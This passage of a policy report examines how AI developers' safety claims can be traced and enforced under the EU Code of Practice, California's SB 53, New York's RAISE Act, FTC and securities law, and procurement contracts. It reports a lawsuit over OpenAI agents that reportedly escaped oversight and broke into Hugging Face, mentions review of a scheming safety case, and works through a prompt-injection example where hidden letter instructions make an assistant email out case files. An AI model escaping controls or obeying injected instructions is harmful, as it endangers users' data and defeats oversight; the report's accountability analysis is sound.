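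If the companies win this argument, they could cite a pre-release test in a Model Report as evidence that a model is safe, but withhold the records of that test from regulators on the grounds that it was research. They shouldn't be able to do this, because the safety claim about the released model depends on those records.

### How many reports the AI Office can check

The AI Office needs people who can read these documents critically. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole, in the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission doesn't seem to have published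 a current headcount for the unit.

A rough calculation shows why these numbers matter. The chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to cover between 5 and 15 providers. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months for one argument about one risk. If ten providers each sent four reports or updates a year, each covering the four risks the chapter names (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), reviewing every risk in every document that thoroughly would take 10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 640 person-months a year, or about 53 people working full time.

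Many updates will need much less work, and the 60 independent experts on the Commission's scientific panel can help. Even so, the AI Office will probably have to choose a few claims to examine closely. It could select some at random, so that companies can't predict which they will have to defend, and others because a release depends on them.

Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened several early cases but imposed no fines in the first year. Those cases still put pressure on companies because other platforms could see what the Commission was asking for.

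### A voluntary code without common tests

Because the Code is voluntary, a company that departs from one of its measures doesn't automatically break the law. A signatory that skipped an outside evaluation could argue that it met Article 55 in some other way. But it would have to explain why it departed from a method it had publicly accepted, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that refuse to sign don't have to explain such departures, but they face closer questioning from the AI Office. This gives them some reason to sign, if the office has enough staff to do the questioning.

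The lack of common tests is a harder problem. A *harmonised standard* is a technical specification that gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity with EU law, so the authorities have to prove otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and codes of practice don't give the same presumption. No harmonised standard yet specifies how a provider should test whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack.

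Instead, the chapter requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This lets the requirements rise as methods improve, whereas a fixed standard could lock in tests that models soon saturate. But two companies could use different tests, tiers and safety margins, reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, and both claim to comply. If a company thought Larch's 40 tasks were enough and the AI Office disagreed, the chapter contains no number that would settle the matter.

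The AI Office could reduce these disputes without waiting for a full standard. The chapter's chairs want it to issue ongoing guidance and the Commission to review the text regularly, perhaps every two years. Early guidance could specify how companies should report a grader's sensitivity, identify the tested checkpoint, and show that they set their threshold before seeing the score. Companies could still choose their own tests, but the AI Office could compare the evidence.

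## United States duties and their enforcement

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California and New York have passed laws on model reports, and six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. Older laws against misleading consumers and investors also apply to safety claims.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

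Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. These details would not help a reader check a safety claim. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

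SB 53 doesn't say how detailed a summary has to be. If Larch's developer were large enough to be covered, it might comply with this:

> We used 40 simulated break-ins to assess Larch's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It succeeded in 35% of attempts, below our threshold of 50%. No outside evaluators took part. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release, as our framework requires.

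A reader learns the score and the threshold, which the company's original sentence left out, but doesn't learn about the 130 refusals, the plain prompt, the grader or the checkpoint. The law encourages developers to match industry best practice in these reports but explicitly doesn't require it.

Large developers must also publish the framework, describing how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and review the evidence before a release. They must comply with it, so a company's own decision rule becomes legally binding if it is specific enough to violate. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This appears to let a company raise a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change a few weeks later.

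Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The duty to keep text covers only what the company wrote in the document and then removed. Larch's transcripts were never in the report, so SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from deleting them.

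The ban on false statements may do more for traceability than the reporting duty. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The summary above might break this rule, because a reader would assume that Larch had tried every task. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could show this much more easily if it had kept its run records.

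Employees sometimes know about evidence that nobody else can see, such as discarded runs. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a category of serious failures that the law defines. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with authority over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions don't mention journalists or outside evaluators. Employees without these safety roles can still report breaches under the state's general whistleblower law.

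Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a $500 million company, which the EU could fine up to €15 million. Penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes a misleading claim breaks the law without facing a fine under it. Buyers can't sue under SB 53, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

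### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they brought the act close to California's law.

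The amendments made the bill much less useful for tracing safety claims. The version the legislature passed in 2025, S. 6953-B, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such duty. It uses most of California's wording on transparency reports, redactions and false statements, with the differences below.

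| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer handles each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
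| Who may sue | The attorney general, and employees over retaliation | The attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Agency in charge | The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which receives the same documents and can write further rules |

Both laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

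The new office could matter more than the size of the fines. Large developers must file a statement with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they pay the office's costs. The office may also consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It does not seem to have issued a rule on test records yet.

Until it writes one, a reader tracing a claim gets nearly the same evidence under both laws.

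| Link of the trace | What SB 53 makes public | What the RAISE Act makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards before a release | The same, in detail |
| Claim | A summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk | The same |
| Threshold | How the company defines its thresholds and tests models against them | The same, in detail |
| Score | A summary of the results | The same |
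| Grading | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Raw outputs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test items | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Checkpoint | The model's release date, but not the version tested | The same |

The two states' laws guarantee the public more than the EU's Code of Practice does, because a large developer always has to publish its framework and a summary of its results. Regulators get much less than they do under the Code, because neither state requires a developer to send anyone an equivalent of the EU's Model Report, which includes sample outputs and details of elicitation.

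### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, although it acknowledged in the model card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber capability. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

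Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on substitute tests and the opinion of internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

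The complaint was possible because OpenAI had published both its rule and its rating of the model, and SB 53 had made the rule binding. But the public couldn't settle the dispute without the results of the substitute tests and the experts' reasons, which the law doesn't require OpenAI to publish in full. The framework's ambiguous wording also helped the company. If the original framework had included the phrase "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" and the test for it, either side could have shown the other to be wrong.

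The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public enforcement action under SB 53 seems to have followed, and New York can't enforce its own law until it takes effect. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company chooses its own safety plan and then only has to follow it and be honest about it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

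The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation can override conflicting state AI laws.

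None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, but they can still pressure a state. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled.

Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act more securely. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, covers developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that matter most for tracing a claim. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes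 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised version isn't out yet.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. A bill that would override stronger state laws therefore now looks less likely to pass. If a federal minimum does become law, someone will have to decide which state rules are "more protective". A state rule requiring companies to keep test records for regulators might not qualify if the federal law required them to publish more but keep fewer records.

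### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
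- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the companies agreed on when they met officials on December 3. By December 31 they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

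The auditor is therefore in place a month before the standards. Comments from the auditor on drafts could help, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards is in a poor position to judge them later. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things and all report success.

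The auditor also checks something narrower than a safety claim. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes for Larch without asking whether 40 tasks, run with the refusals left on, support the claim that it is below the threshold. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the quoted terms don't require the company to publish anything.

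The Accord sets no penalty for a signatory that misses a deadline. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a voluntary framework and repeats the president's term for it, "self-policing". The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law.

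A company that tells customers it follows the Accord when it doesn't may face indirect consequences. The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes. Under SB 53, a false claim to follow the Accord could also be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### Claims that need a reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's *substantiation doctrine*, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it. Without that basis, the claim can be deceptive even if nobody proves it false, because an objective claim implies that the company has evidence.

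The FTC set out how much evidence it expects in a policy statement attached to its 1984 decision against the drug company Thompson Medical. The amount depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that states how much evidence it has, as in "tests prove", needs at least that much.

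Suppose Larch's model report contained this invented sentence, and the company repeated it on its sales page:

> Our testing shows that Larch cannot meaningfully help an attacker break into a company network.

The first step is to work out what a reasonable customer would understand the sentence to mean. They would take "our testing shows" to mean that the company had run relevant tests, and "help an attacker" to refer to a person using Larch. The next step is to look at the evidence the company held on the day it published the sentence. It had tested Larch working alone, with a plain prompt and its refusals on, and Larch's attempts to break in had still succeeded 35% of the time. The company had not tested people using the model, so it had no reasonable basis for the claim. A good study a month later couldn't change that, although it could support a new claim from then on.

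The company would have a basis for saying that Larch succeeded in 35% of attempts under those conditions, but it might still mislead readers if it left out the refusals.

The last factor in the FTC's list could give voluntary standards some legal weight. If most experts came to regard STREAM's criteria or an outside evaluation as the normal support for a claim about biological risk, the FTC could argue that a company with neither lacked a reasonable basis for its claim. No court seems to have ruled on this argument for a frontier model's safety claim.

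The FTC has applied the doctrine to AI products. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the model behind the tool had been built to classify academic writing. In its final order of August 2025, the FTC barred Workado from making claims about how well such tools work unless it had competent and reliable evidence when it made them, and required it to keep that evidence. Workado had applied a result for one kind of material to another, a mistake familiar from model reports. It settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

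A frontier developer would have better defences. It could argue that a model report is a technical document for researchers, or that "low risk" is an opinion. These arguments get weaker when the company quotes the report in its marketing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

### The FTC's inquiries

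On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials.

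Requesting marketing materials and incident records together suits a substantiation case because investigators can compare each public claim with what the company knew when it made the claim. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes misleading claims about product safety as one subject of the inquiry and reports that the FTC planned to make senior executives of both companies testify under oath. Their testimony could supply facts missing from the documents, such as who chose a threshold and whether they had already seen the score.

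A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC hasn't announced a case against either company. Its investigations are usually confidential, so the public may learn nothing about the evidence unless the agency sues or settles.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has gone further, but under its general laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the first state lawsuit over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reports of the complaint mention public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53.

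The definitions in SB 53 may explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that only damages property counts only if it involves a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage, or deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. The Hugging Face attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to Bonta's office, but it may not have met any of these conditions. The Unfair Competition Law does not impose them.

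Part of California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's safety claims. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls its safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). To decide whether the promises were deceptive, the court will need records of what the controls were and when anyone checked them.

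Getting those records has been slow. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

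Other states may follow. A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August that they intended to take "decisive action", and pointed out that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

### Misleading investors

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so its safety claims can also lead to shareholder lawsuits. The company would lose revenue if a regulator reversed a model's release, so a claim that a model is below a threshold may be important to investors deciding whether to buy shares.

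Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is one of the two federal laws that matter most. It lets people who bought shares issued in a public offering sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Section 11 covers a model report only if the company made the report part of that document, but it also covers a claim from the report that the document repeats.

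Other statements, including those in later model reports, fall under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Shareholders who sue under the rule have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it. The SEC can also bring cases, without proving reliance or loss. In January 2025 it settled a case with Presto Automation, a listed company that had claimed its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders had needed human help.

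Safety claims are often opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document can still be misleading if it omits facts about how the company reached it and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Suppose Larch's developer wrote, "We believe Larch is below our threshold for cyberattack capability." Even if its managers sincerely believed this, leaving out 130 refusals could make the statement misleading, because investors would probably assume that Larch had attempted the tasks.

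Securities law doesn't consistently reward companies for disclosing more. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. Courts also tend to dismiss legal claims over vague phrases such as "committed to safety", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Shareholders generally have to set out specific facts before they can demand a company's internal records, and a company gives them such facts when it publishes a precise safety claim with its method. Unless some other law requires these details, a cautious lawyer may advise leaving them out.

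### A published summary or a method on file

Under the two state laws, the public learns what a company concluded, and general law can punish the company if that conclusion misleads people. Neither guarantees that the evidence still exists when someone asks for it. Companies usually have to preserve documents once they expect a lawsuit, but by then they may have deleted the transcripts of a test they ran a year earlier. The RAISE Act's original duty to keep replicable records would have closed this gap without requiring companies to publish any test questions.

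Developers' first serious argument against more detail is that it would destroy trade secrets. xAI made this argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires a summary of training data. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." It also claimed that the law violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reported.

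That ruling was preliminary and is a weak guide to how courts would treat a law that requires more disclosure. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", and the Institute for Law & AI points out that it doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. Companies would have a much stronger case against a law that made them publish their best elicitation methods, while a duty to show those methods to a regulator in confidence would be easier to defend.

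Cost is another objection. OpenAI told California's governor in 2025 that large companies can absorb compliance costs but young ones often can't. A year later it asked California to extend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But SB 53's main reporting duties already exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and testing software produces most of the necessary logs automatically. Keeping a run record would cost far less than constant monitoring.

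Companies also object to different rules in each state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel for one consistent national standard. This objection is a reason to ask for the same records everywhere. Many of the companies affected already prepare detailed Model Reports for the EU, and a state could accept those reports and ask for the underlying files only when it doubts a claim.

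New York's new office is the most likely place to start. It could require each large developer to submit a list of the records behind every claim about catastrophic risk and to produce any of them on request. The records would include the checkpoint's hash, the number of runs, the elicitation log and the grader's verdicts. The office's power to add reporting requirements seems broad enough to cover the list. It is less clear whether that power covers a duty to keep the records, so the legislature may have to restore the sentence it removed.

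## Procurement rules that require the evidence

A regulator can demand only the evidence the law allows, and companies can challenge that law in court, as xAI did with California's rules on training data. A buyer can refuse to buy until the seller provides its test records, and the contract can give the buyer the right to repeat the tests. The seller can decline the sale if it finds these terms too intrusive.

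Evidence obtained this way often stays between the two parties, because sellers ask buyers to sign confidentiality agreements. Public buyers also have less freedom than private ones. EU procurement law requires conditions to be related and proportionate to the purchase, and US federal rules favour the terms on which companies normally sell commercial products. A city buying a tool to summarise council minutes would struggle to justify asking for the transcripts of a bioweapons test, but a health agency that gives an AI agent access to patient records could reasonably ask how the developer had tested it against hijacking.

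### What US agencies have to ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued two memos on buying AI. The general one, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, tells agencies to test systems before buying them where practicable, and to write continued testing and monitoring into their contracts.

The other memo, M-26-04, is the one in which Vought told agencies to ask for model cards. It has two levels of disclosure.

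| Level | What the agency requests | Does it include the test method? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | An acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; a way to report bad outputs | No |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Bias test results; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy; system prompts and filters; any changes a reseller has made | Only for the bias tests |

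An agency therefore has to ask for a card but not for the method behind it. Vought notes that cards often include risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't require a card to identify the checkpoint, the grader or the threshold.

A footnote gives agencies a way to ask for more by letting them use a vendor's disclosures to compare bids, if the solicitation lists this as an evaluation factor. An agency could therefore announce that it will favour bidders whose safety claims it can trace. The memo discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters, but a run record doesn't have to contain those. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It encourages buyers of national security systems to follow it but doesn't bind them.

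### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use. Its clause on language models took effect on October 19, 2026, after sellers criticised two drafts. GSA issued it as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause overrides the seller's commercial terms, so a seller can't use its terms of service to forbid tests that the clause allows.

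The provisions below are the most useful for tracing a claim. They come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post for private buyers.

| Subject | What the agency gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The right to run its own automated benchmarks on the product as its users have it | The seller must make only "best efforts" to supply the tools |
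| Adding or replacing a model | 30 days' written notice | If another company retires the model, the seller has five business days to pass on that company's notice |
| A change that weakens guardrails or truthfulness | Notice within seven days, with the evaluation approach and the negative effects found | The seven days start when the seller identifies the change, so the notice may come after it |
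| Successor models | Access to the old and new versions together, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | "Reasonable efforts" only |
| Security incidents | A report within 72 hours, and evidence preserved for 90 days | Only incidents that may affect government data |

The right to test matters most, because it applies to the product the agency will actually use and not to a bare model.

The clause does less to reveal the developer's own methods. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that an agency can request documentation and testing methods linked to the "unbiased AI principles", the administration's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. An agency that wants the method behind a claim about cyberattacks would be wise to add its own contract term.

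GSA also uses the word "traceability", but in a different sense. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the product must provide a summary of any intermediate steps it records, such as searches or actions by an agent. This can help an agency investigate a bad answer, but it doesn't show how anyone tested the model before the sale.

Agencies may keep their own tests secret too. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft let agencies test without warning and withhold their methods unless they used the results against the seller. Secrecy stops a seller from tuning its product to the test. But a seller that may lose money over a score should be able to trace it, so the exception is necessary.

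### European and Canadian terms

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI require suppliers to give buyers more information about their methods. A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, with one set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Public bodies can choose whether to attach the clauses to a contract. Under the high-risk set, the supplier must provide technical documentation that lets the buyer or a third party assess whether the system complies. This documentation follows the AI Act's list for high-risk systems, which includes the testing procedures, the metrics, and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. The buyer can also audit the supplier.

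These clauses concern the finished system, so a supplier that builds on another company's model may have detailed records only for its own part. They also leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that attaches them without adding remedies will have no agreed consequence if the supplier breaks them.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department that licenses proprietary software for this purpose must obtain every released version and keep it safe. It must also keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside reviewers. With a copy of each version, a department can rerun a disputed test years later. Few frontier developers would hand over their model, so a department that buys access over the internet would need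 a substitute, such as the developer's promise to keep the old checkpoint available.

### A set of terms that would make a claim traceable

The draft below combines the strongest parts of these rules and fills their gaps. "The product" means the model together with the filters, tools and standing instructions that the buyer will use. "The seller" means whoever signs the contract, which may be a reseller.

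| Term | Draft wording | What it is for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim inventory | "The seller attaches a list of its safety claims, with the system tested, the test, the scoring and the decision rule for each. Every claim applies to the product unless the list says otherwise." | Turns a sales statement into a promise about the product | Some hours of work if the developer has good records, and much more if it doesn't |
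| Run records | "The seller ensures that the records of every run behind these claims are kept for six years after the final payment, and produces them within ten working days of a request." | Preserves the evidence for a dispute | Little for storage, more for protecting hazardous material |
| Retesting | "The buyer may test the product before accepting it and at any time afterwards. Nobody may train a model on the buyer's test questions." | Checks the claim on the product as delivered | Staff time and computing for each test |
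| Notice of changes | "The seller gives 30 days' notice of any change to the product and states which claims still hold. It reports emergency changes within two working days." | Stops an old score from covering a new system | Slower updates, and the expense of running two versions |
| Auditor's access | "An auditor chosen by the buyer may examine confidential evidence in a secure place and publish a statement of what it checked." | Covers evidence that the buyer may not see or can't judge | Several hundred thousand dollars for a full audit, less for a single claim |
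| Remedies | "If a claim proves false for the product, the buyer may withhold 20% of the fees until the seller corrects the fault. After 45 days it may terminate and recover the cost of switching." | Gives the seller a reason to fix the fault quickly | A higher price, and perhaps fewer bidders |

The six years match the basic time limit for a case under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A reseller should also attach a letter in which the developer accepts the terms on records, retesting and auditors. Without that letter, the reseller may be promising evidence it can't obtain.

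A small buyer can't afford every term, but it could drop the audit and keep the inventory and the right to retest, which together let it compare the tested configuration with the delivered one. Zava suggests trying out such rights during a pilot, for instance by running a benchmark on the production service. This would show whether the access works while the buyer can still choose another product.

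In the US, GSA's clause requires the seller to delete government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. The product's answers in the agency's own tests may count as government data, so the officer should exempt those records in writing before the contract closes.

### A purchase where the tested system was not the one sold

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants to pay a reseller $1.2 million a year for an assistant built on Larch. The assistant reads letters from the public, opens case files and sends email. Somebody could hide instructions in a letter, such as an order to email a case file to an outside address, and the assistant might follow them. The agency requires that such attacks succeed no more than 3% of the time.

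The reseller's bid says, "In testing, hidden instructions succeeded in 1% of attempts." This figure comes from the developer's model report, which records 4 successes in 400 attacks. The claim inventory shows that the developer tested Larch with its attack filter on and without any tools. The reseller's product can access email and files, and its description doesn't mention the filter.

Because of this mismatch, the agency tests the product before accepting it. Of 300 attacks, 27 succeed. That is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 13% if the attempts are independent, so the product clearly fails. The reseller replies that its claim was true, which it was for the developer's test. But under the contract, each claim applies to the product unless the inventory says otherwise, and the reseller had recorded the test conditions without limiting the claim to them. The agency can therefore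 refuse the product. It would have had much less to rely on if it had collected only a model card.

The reseller then finds that the filter was off and turns it on. In a second test, 6 of 300 attacks succeed. The rate is 2%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 4%, so the agency still can't tell whether the product meets the limit. Its test plan called for a larger round in this case, so it runs 1,500 new attacks. Of these, 30 succeed, and the interval narrows to 1.4% to 2.8%. The agency accepts the product.

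The agency has now run 2,100 attacks. If a person spends two minutes checking each one, the work takes 70 hours. The agency can reuse its attacks when the seller changes the model, so later tests should take less work.

### Enforcement

An agency can reject a seller most easily before paying. If the solicitation requires the claim inventory, the agency can turn down a bid without one. Competitors help enforce this requirement, because a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office if the agency excused only the winner from it.

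After the award, the agency can withhold payment or terminate if the contract allows it. GSA's clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that if the government terminates for cause, the seller's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. For the benefits agency, the cap would be $300,000. If decommissioning the assistant cost $500,000, the agency would have to pay the other $200,000, which gives it a reason to keep a poor product.

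A seller that keeps failing can be temporarily banned from federal contracts, or *debarred*. GSA (2026) tells its staff to refer serious performance problems to the official who can impose the ban. Debarring one of the few frontier developers would also hurt the agencies that use its products, so GSA would probably do it only in an extreme case.

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false payment claim to the federal government or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty that in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600 for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and normally keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

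If the reseller had known the filter was off and still sent invoices based on the 1% figure, it could have been liable. So could the developer, despite having no contract with the agency, if it had knowingly supplied a false figure for the bid. An honest mistake wouldn't be enough for liability. If the agency had paid $300,000 for a product worth $200,000 in its actual condition, the damages would be three times the $100,000 loss, or $300,000, plus a penalty for each false invoice.

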